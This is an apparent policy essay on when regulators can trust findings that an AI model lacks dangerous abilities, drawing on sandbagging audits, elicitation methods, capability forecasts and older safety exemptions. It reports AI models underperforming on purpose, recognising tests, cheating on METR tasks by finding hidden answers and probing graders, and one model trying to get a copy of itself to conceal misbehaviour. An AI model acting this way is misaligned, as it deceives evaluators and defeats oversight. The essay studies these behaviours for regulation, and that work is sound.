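The UK AI Security Institute ran a more realistic exercise, in which the auditors did not know which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Some of the honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It judged only one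 of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it considered fit to deploy was one of the two that underperformed on purpose.

The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They got two of the five right, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half. But training on one correct example of the task was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The auditors missed one of them because they ran out of time to train it on hacking tasks, and the researchers later found that doing so would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

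The auditors' job was hard because training also helped honest models, so a jump in the score did not prove deception. One honest model gained 10 points on a science test, and a small model that the auditors knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems.

A regulator considering an inability case doesn't need proof of whether the model was hiding a dangerous ability or learned it quickly. If an evaluator can bring out the ability by training the model on one example, so can an attacker with the weights, and the harm is the same either way. The regulator should therefore judge the model by its score after training. This can occasionally be unfair to a developer. Several models that weren't hiding any ability became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after training because their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to copy the winning moves from the example.

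The example also has to come from the task being tested. Training on other tasks exposed the model that sandbagged on almost everything, but not the one that sandbagged only on hacking. The power-grid developer would therefore have to train its model on successful attacks. Showing that training had improved the model at mathematics would prove very little about whether it was holding back on attacks.

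Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to restore full performance in models trained to underperform than in a model that started underperforming on its own. Both sandbagging models in the main exercise came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. The study used ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed.

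*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a way to recover hidden abilities without retraining. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it held back, then set a small part of that activity to the value it had during honest answers. On 11 models built to underperform, this recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap between the score when holding back and the real score, about the same as fine-tuning. The comparison needs only two to five pairs of examples. But the researchers used the password to get the honest examples, and an evaluator facing an unfamiliar model would have to get them some other way.

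The results also depend on how the model was built. The method recovered 99, 94 and 44 per cent of the gap on three models from an earlier group of researchers, and it failed completely against one other way of suppressing an ability. Adding random noise to the models, which others had proposed as a way to reveal sandbagging, failed on all 11. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, also give inconsistent results. They correctly pointed to one sandbagger in the British exercise, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes perform differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

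### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, it can hold back on tests alone. Le and colleagues used rewards to train a small model to answer wrongly when a prompt's wording suggested an evaluation, and correctly otherwise. When they tried wording that it hadn't seen in training, the model answered 85 per cent of questions correctly in ordinary use and 4 per cent when the prompt suggested a test. It had therefore learned to react to the general idea of an evaluation, not just to particular phrases.

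Any careful evaluator would be suspicious of a score of 4 per cent on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing would score higher. Underperformance would be much harder to notice if the model imitated a weaker one, as the British auditors found.

Leading models now show some of this awareness without being trained to underperform. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and saw it reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

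METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is ambiguous for the same reason when the model detects that it is being tested.

Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think that even basic monitoring would probably catch today's models doing this. Monitoring wouldn't catch a model whose developer had directly trained it to do badly, since such a model doesn't need to reason about underperforming. A weak model is less likely to recognise a test and plan around it, but a developer can't rely on this without other evidence that the model is weak, because the argument would be circular.

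### Eleven hours or 270

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, but could not settle on a score because the model cheated. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual software. On one task, the model found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, it used its trial submissions to extract information about the tests used to grade it.

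METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

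According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed results can change the estimate greatly.

Even the lowest estimate gives little support to an inability argument. METR's low-risk finding for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on time horizons staying below 20 hours, and the new interval of 5 to 40 hours extends well past that. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That may be reasonable, but the regulator would be accepting a forecast supported by the developer's own figures, because the independent test had not produced a usable result.

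How to count cheating also depends on the harm in question. Stealing the answer shows very little about whether a model can do months of honest research, but finding a hole in the testing software is the kind of hacking that evaluators worry about. If the power-grid developer's model were to fail a challenge but break into the computer that graded it, the regulator should count the break-in as evidence that the model can hack.

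### When the test differs from the task

A model can also fail a test because the proxy task differs from the real one. Goemans and colleagues assume in their hacking template that the challenges represent real attacks, and Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for a similar assumption in DeepMind's safety case. Most of the gpt-oss tests also used harmless proxies. An attacker might find a way around the step that the model failed, or have a colleague do it.

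But proxy tasks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AI models were already beating experts on written tests about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether this knowledge would help people with almost no laboratory experience.

The study's 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, were randomly assigned to one of two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The graders didn't know which group each participant was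 in.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three central tasks. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

The trial was too small for a developer to cite it as proof that the models gave no help. On the completion figures alone, the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

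Hong and colleagues got a somewhat better estimate by combining the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution.

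Counting only the people who finished also hid some of AI's help. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of those steps. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in 16, and a regulator that looked only at the final completion rate would miss this.

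The experts misjudged how hard the work was. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, while the forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent. Yet more than half of the participants managed to grow cells without AI, a task people had expected beginners to find difficult. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to start with the easiest route to harm, but this trial suggests that even specialists may not know which route that is.

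The trial still shows that a high score on a written test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous when a beginner uses it. A developer whose model does well on such tests could run a similar trial and argue that novices gain little from the model. But that argument would apply only to novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong. An experienced biologist would ask better questions and recognise more of the wrong answers.

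### Claims that tests can support

Tests support a claim of inability well when the model falls far short of a simple task that the harm clearly requires, even after capable people have tried hard to make it succeed. OpenAI's evidence about hacking came close to this. People who knew how to improve the model trained it with a stated budget, and it still couldn't get through any of the simulated networks without hints. It would probably have failed even if they had slightly misjudged the attacker's skill or missed a useful tool.

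Simple tasks help because evaluators can tell whether the model succeeded and show it how to do better. Greenblatt and colleagues expect training to become less reliable at bringing out a model's hidden abilities when those abilities exceed those of the people giving the examples. This problem is smaller for the weak models that developers are most likely to want exempted, because people can usually do the tasks those models fail.

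The power-grid developer's claim is less secure. Its model solved 9 of the 50 challenges, while apprentices averaged 20. If the challenges are a random sample of such tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true level is about 5 to 15 out of 50. The gap is therefore probably real, but it leaves little margin for errors from poor elicitation or unrepresentative challenges.

The regulator could have an outside team train the model on worked solutions to similar challenges and then repeat the test. If the score rose to 10, the developer would have a much better case, at least for now. If it rose to 17, the safety margin would be almost gone, and the regulator should refuse the exemption without investigating whether the model had been hiding its ability.

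Even after a good result, the developer should claim only what the tests covered. It could say that the model remains well below an apprentice's level at finding and exploiting software flaws after an expert team with a stated budget has tried to improve it. To say that the model can't help anyone attack a power grid, the developer would also have to show that every plausible attack needs those skills.

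## How quickly does a finding of inability go out of date?

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "High" level for hacking in the company's safety policy, but not the top level, "Critical". A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results from the hardest simulated company network it had built. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

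OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 Sol still looks right. But a statement that all OpenAI's models fell short of Critical would have been out of date in less than a month, because the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September.

A developer can base an application on a claim about one fixed set of weights or about a model line, meaning the models it has now and those it will build during the exemption. For example, it might claim that version 2.1 of its model is too weak to help anyone attack a power grid, or that all the models in the line are. It needs the broader claim if it wants to know before training that its next model will be exempt.

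### What makes a finding old

A finding of inability about a model line soon goes out of date because developers keep training better models. Further training shouldn't affect a finding about a fixed model, but developers sometimes change a model's weights without changing its name. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved at another point in the model's development). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A permission for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both checkpoints unless it identified the exact weights.

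Better tools, better prompts and cheaper computation can all make a model more useful to attackers while its weights stay the same. Cheaper computation helps because the attacker can afford more attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. The amateur in Goemans and colleagues' template has up to $1,000, enough for 11 attempts at the higher price or 840 at the lower. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, a price cut of that size would raise the chance of at least one success from about 10 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

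Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that two models may be dangerous only in combination. That danger can also arise after a model has been tested. If a competitor releases a model that is much better at planning, an attacker can use it with version 2.1, and the developer's tests no longer cover what the attacker would do.

Changes in defences can strengthen or weaken the developer's claim. An old model becomes less dangerous when a power company installs security updates, but if the company connects its control systems to the internet, it creates a target the red team had no reason to consider.

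Finally, the tests go out of date. If solutions leak onto the internet, later models may learn them in training and score higher than their abilities warrant. This mostly causes false alarms, though a model that has seen a test might also recognise it and deliberately underperform. Tests can become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly full marks. A saturated test can still show that a weak model is weak, but the regulator can no longer use it to measure how fast the best models are improving.

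AISI and METR have both found it hard to measure the best models with their existing tasks. The longest task in AISI's main set of hacking tests takes an expert 12 hours, and the best models now succeed so often that AISI can calculate a time horizon only by limiting how much text the models process on each task. METR (2026) reports that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Longer tests are expensive to build. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

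### A formula for a model line

A regulator can estimate how long a finding about a model line will last if it knows how fast the developer's models are improving. Suppose it measures hacking ability as a time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. The developer's best model has a measured horizon of H, which the regulator multiplies by a factor m to allow for under-elicitation. If the horizon doubles every D months, the developer's best model after t months will have a horizon of m × H × 2^(t/D). The finding expires when this reaches the threshold, T. Solving for t gives the validity period:

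t = D × log2(T / (m × H))

For example, let H be 5 hours, T be 40 hours and m be 2. The ratio in brackets is 40 / 10 = 4, so the horizon has to double twice to reach the threshold. The table shows how long that takes at three doubling times, and how a different m changes the result.

| Doubling time (D) | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
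| 7 months | 21 months | 14 months | 7 months |

The doubling times are all real estimates. METR's earlier figure was seven months. In January 2026 it calculated 89 days for models released since 2024, and later estimates are closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of their computing budget spent on reinforcement learning.

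If the regulator overestimates T by a factor of two, or underestimates m or H by the same factor, the formula gives a validity period that is one doubling time too long. With m at 8, the developer in the example would get no exemption. That value isn't absurdly high, because an attacker who can retry in private may need only a 5 per cent success rate, and the same model can do much longer tasks at that rate than at 50 per cent.

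The formula also gives the safety margin the developer needs for a permission of a given length. For a one-year permission, the threshold has to be 3.3 times the corrected horizon (m × H) if D is seven months, 8 times if D is four months, and 17 times if D is 89 days.

### Which doubling time?

AISI's estimates show how uncertain D can be. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A regulator that allowed two doublings in November 2025 would have set an expiry date in March 2027. The February estimate would have moved that date to around the start of September 2026.

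The forecast looks worse for a single company. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 80 per cent reliability. About eight months later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, every time. Eight hours is 30 times 16 minutes, or about 4.9 doublings. With no correction for under-elicitation, the formula gives 39 months for that improvement if D is 8 months, 23 months if D is 4.7 months, and 14 months even if D is 89 days.

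Part of the error comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best model at hacking at the time. Six tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. But a regulator could easily choose the wrong starting point in the same way if a developer submitted its mid-range model as evidence about the whole line. H should come from the developer's strongest model, even if it is unreleased.

Progress may also be speeding up because AI companies use their own models for research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. It also warned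 that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily judge the estimate.

If better models speed up the work on their successors, the doubling time D shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Two doublings then take 7.2 months instead of 8, but five take 13.4 months instead of 20. A regulator that doesn't know whether progress is accelerating therefore takes much less risk with a short permission than with a long one.

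These doubling times may also be too short for the abilities behind many harms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily reward a model for success. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

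Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that models completed reliably in this work grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason not to apply a doubling time from programming tests to laboratory work, where feedback is slow and much can go wrong. The slower growth is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, and developers can train models on that result. The regulator should measure D on the skill that the harm requires, though for biological weapons it may have no reliable figure for the formula.

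### Sudden jumps and uncertain thresholds

The formula assumes steady growth, but on the Zero Energy test OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every completed run. AISI gave the models a machine with network access but no login details, and told them to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

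The network was easier to attack than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the weaknesses, which include a mistake in the router's settings that let the models reach protected systems directly. An important Windows protection was off, and there were no human defenders. These conditions limit what the test shows about real companies, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, assuming it faced the same network. Among the newer models, a typical success cost $429 in computation with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

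Jumps like this are likely on any test that requires a long series of steps. If an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 70 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. A regulator that looked only at completed attacks could see almost none for a long time and then see the model succeed regularly. It would get more warning from the average number of steps completed, which AISI reports for another of its simulated networks, "The Last Ones".

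The security company Irregular found that the improvement also varied with the difficulty of the task. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on challenges it rates as Easy, from 15 to 30 per cent on Medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on Hard ones. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. A regulator would estimate a much faster rate of progress from the Easy challenges than from the Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the ratings were a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for that model.

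The threshold may be even less certain than the rate of progress. It might be a horizon of 20, 40 or 80 hours. In the example where m is 2 and D is four months, these thresholds give validity periods of 4, 8 and 12 months. The regulator could choose the lowest credible threshold and accept that some developers will have to renew sooner than necessary. That seems better than averaging the three, since a late renewal can do more harm than an early one.

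### One model that stays the same

The formula does not work for a fixed model. D measures how quickly developers build better models, and version 2.1 doesn't become stronger when version 3 comes out. It becomes more useful to an attacker only as people find better ways to use it. Let g be the factor by which methods invented after the tests could multiply the model's time horizon, in addition to the correction m for what evaluators missed with existing methods. The finding holds as long as:

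m × H × g < T

With the earlier figures, g has to stay below 4. We can't work out from this limit when the finding will go out of date, because g might reach 4 in a year or never.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated such gains for methods including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. It expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These figures come from an earlier generation of models. Developers now build many of the same methods into a model before release, which probably leaves less for outsiders to add. The figures also can't go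 directly into the formula, because five times as much training computation doesn't mean a time horizon five times as long.

AISI has newer evidence that letting a fixed model work for longer is one way to get more from it. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. On simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

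But AISI found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. A weak model tends to get stuck, and more time doesn't help it much. OpenAI's attempts to train gpt-oss to hack also produced little improvement. These results suggest that g is smaller for the weak models that developers most want to exempt, although nobody has shown that it stays small for several years. A finding about a fixed, weak model could reasonably last longer than one about the same developer's model line.

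### Claims that lapsed and claims that lasted

Developers have usually given up inability claims because they became unsure of them, rather than because a model had demonstrably crossed the threshold. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its ordinary safeguards. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter ones because, unlike with its earlier models, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 definitely could give such help.

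OpenAI's claims about hacking went out of date in much the same way. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch. In August, it said it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra, and less than a month later it classified Astra as Critical. This took about seven months. OpenAI then had to rely on safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, a large improvement on 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a refusal rate is not evidence of inability.

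Anthropic's February 2026 claim to be below its threshold for automated research may no longer hold for its newer models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying in November that, based on METR's study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" "has already been crossed". This is one researcher's interpretation, and METR's estimate of the speed-up was very uncertain. Six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. If doubling the rate of progress counts as dramatic, reasonable people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the threshold has been crossed.

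The inability claims that still stood in late 2026 were narrower:

- OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold" for hacking. AISI's later test supports this for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Irregular said of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol that "neither model solved an Elite challenge". Astra's other scores rose so much that this may not be true of its successors.
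- Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, and not through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

None of these claims would help a developer much in getting an exemption. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached High, and a model may be dangerous long before it can do Elite challenges. But the claims do show that a company can still credibly state what a strong model cannot do if it names the model and the level of difficulty.

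### Open weights

Clymer and colleagues want auditors to revoke certifications when new evidence undermines a safety case, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A finding of inability for such a model must therefore stay true for as long as those copies are useful to an attacker.

That might not be forever, because an attacker has less reason to use an old open-weight model once a better one is available. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about four months behind the best closed models on individual hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for a later model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's hacking index. If the gap stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match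 GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the latest jumps in capability.

Old open-weight models stay useful after stronger ones appear, because they are cheap to run for jobs that attackers want to repeat thousands of times, and because people build software around them. So a developer would be only partly right to argue from these figures that its weak model will be obsolete within a year and the finding need not last any longer. That argument also depends on someone else publishing a stronger model without safeguards, which the regulator may be trying to prevent.

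The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how a model can have a real ability even when it is described as weaker than others. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". In 41 tests involving flaws in Chrome's software, Kimi K3 never gained full control by running its own code, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

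Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it only three months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A provider could cite the first finding as evidence of weakness under a test that compares a model with the most advanced ones, but under a test based on what the model can do, the single success matters more, particularly since anyone with the weights can keep trying.

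Under the European Commission's rule, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This seems to leave the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But if that provider is exempt, it no longer has to assess systemic risk, and neither does the modifier, so nobody is responsible for checking what a small amount of fine-tuning could do.

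Under the Commission's fallback rule, a modifier who can't find out or estimate how much computation a model's original training used has a limit of a third of 10^23 FLOP if the model is outside the systemic-risk class. This has an odd effect on exempt models. A modifier who knows that an exempt model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can use 4 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider, but one who can't find out or estimate that figure reaches the limit after using less than a hundredth as much. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently exceed the limit.

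Even a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Someone who modifies a model in the systemic-risk class must also meet the duties for that class, because the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too. This presumption does not seem to cover modified versions of an exempt model, since the Commission has already accepted that the original lacks those capabilities. A modified version could still enter the class by another route, such as designation.

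A developer can try to make g smaller before it publishes the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities were not noticeably worse. Filtering the data in this way protects much better than training a model to refuse.

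But the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who can find the right papers doesn't need the model to remember them. Filtering is also likely to work less well against hacking, because attackers need much the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful to ordinary programmers.

The power-grid developer's model has a horizon of 5 hours, so with m at 2 and a threshold of 40 hours, later methods could improve it fourfold before it reached the threshold. If those methods doubled the model's horizon every year, that would take only two years. A model with a horizon of 30 minutes could improve fortyfold, which would take just over five years at the same rate. In practice the gains would probably slow as users reached the limits of what the model had learned, so the weaker model might never become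 dangerous. The regulator could reasonably let the developer publish the weaker model but require the stronger one to stay on servers where somebody can still switch it off.

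## How older safety law exempts things shown to be harmless

Safety regulators have long exempted things shown to be harmless. American laboratories can keep weakened strains of plague without the controls that apply to ordinary plague, and many plastics skip the review required for other new chemicals. These exemptions depend on properties that a laboratory can measure. US law also lets companies sell a medical device because it resembles an older one, and metal hips sold under this rule harmed thousands of people.

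### Weakened germs

The closest precedent for an inability exemption is the US rules on select agents, which are germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health. eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins* includes smallpox, Ebola and the plague bacterium. Anyone who wants to work with an attenuated strain, which has lost much of its power to cause disease, can ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services to exclude it. The Secretary may do so if they find that the strain "does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The strain stays fully regulated until the applicant hears that the exclusion has been granted.

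According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, applicants should describe the mutations that weakened the strain and give measurements of their effect in animals or plants. They should also show how often the mutations reverse on their own and how hard it would be to restore the virulence by engineering. An AI developer could similarly report how much fine-tuning it took to make the model dangerous, or how much fine-tuning it tried without success, much as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

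The exclusion ends automatically if anyone manipulates the strain in a way that "restores or enhances its virulence". The laboratory that made the change must then follow the select-agent rules for the new strain, including getting approval before certain experiments. The rule sets no minimum size for the change, so altering one gene could be enough. The European Commission's rule for modified AI models, by contrast, depends on how much computation the modifier used.

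Toxins have a separate exclusion for small amounts, which lets a principal investigator hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. The limit applies to everything under that person's control, so dividing a larger stock among several freezers doesn't qualify it for the exclusion. Even under the exclusion, anyone who transfers the toxin must record who is receiving it and why they need it, and must report suspicious activity. The government can inspect those records without warning.

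The rules also let a laboratory use a related strain with equivalent properties to test its method of killing a germ. But if some strains are known to be harder to kill, the laboratory must test those too. AI evaluators need a similar rule for elicitation, since a method that works on models trained to underperform may fail on other models.

Even an exclusion based on good biology can cover something dangerous. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium that was excluded from the select-agent rules. The strain was weak because it had trouble acquiring iron. Tests after his death found hereditary haemochromatosis, a condition that overloads the body with iron. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested in 2011 that this may have given the bacteria the iron they lacked. Nobody had modified the strain,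 so a rule about modification would not have helped. An AI model could become dangerous in a similar way if its user has another model that supplies a capability it lacks.

### Substances that cannot cause a major accident

European law on chemical sites came even closer to the language of inability. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1997), sites with large amounts of dangerous substances had to produce a safety report. Article 9(6) allowed a shorter report where particular substances were "in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard". The national authority had to be satisfied of this, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 June 1998 on harmonised criteria for dispensations* (1998) listed four acceptable grounds:

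- The substance is a solid that could not release dangerous matter or energy in normal conditions or in any reasonably foreseeable abnormal ones.
- The packaging and quantity are such that even the largest possible release could not create a major-accident hazard.
- The quantity is so small, and other dangerous substances are so far away, that it could neither cause a major accident itself nor set one off elsewhere.
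- The substance falls into a dangerous class by its general classification, but that classification is inappropriate because it cannot create a major-accident hazard.

The exemption ground based on distance dealt with dangerous combinations by making operators consider what else was nearby. Most AI inability cases ignore such combinations. Considering them is much easier with storage tanks, which stay in place, than with models that anyone can connect over the internet.

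The relief was modest, because the operator still had to report on any remaining hazards, review the report at least every five years, and revise it if a modification could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. National authorities also had to send the Commission a list of the sites that benefited, with reasons. The Commission passed the lists to a committee of member states, so a government that granted relief too freely would have had to justify it to the others.

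The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) called the relief "little used" and inadequate, because it could not take a harmless substance out of the directive altogether. A new system for classifying chemicals was about to bring more substances under the law, whether or not they could cause a major accident. If the number of sites rose by 5 per cent, industry would pay about €8 million more a year. The Commission estimated that handling requests for EU-wide exemptions would cost about €300,000 a year.

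The Commission therefore proposed a broader system, which EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010) describes. The system would have let the Commission exempt a substance across the EU and let national authorities exempt individual sites. It would also have let the Commission add dangerous substances that the classification had missed.

The final law was much stricter. The old directive and its relief ended in 2015, and Article 4 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) now provides for a different kind of exclusion, for which the Commission assesses whether it is "impossible in practice" for a substance to cause a release that could create a major accident, in normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. The Commission considers the substance's physical form, inherent properties, maximum concentration in mixtures and, where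 relevant, packaging. A member state that wants an exclusion must supply evidence such as the substance's boiling point, toxicity, reactivity, and conditions of storage and use.

Even if the evidence is good enough, the Commission can only propose an exclusion, which the European Parliament and the Council then have to pass as legislation. Article 4 doesn't say what would end an exclusion, so presumably that would take legislation too. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022, mentions no substance excluded in this way. The procedure makes some sense for a chemical, whose properties don't change, but an AI model might be obsolete before the legislature voted.

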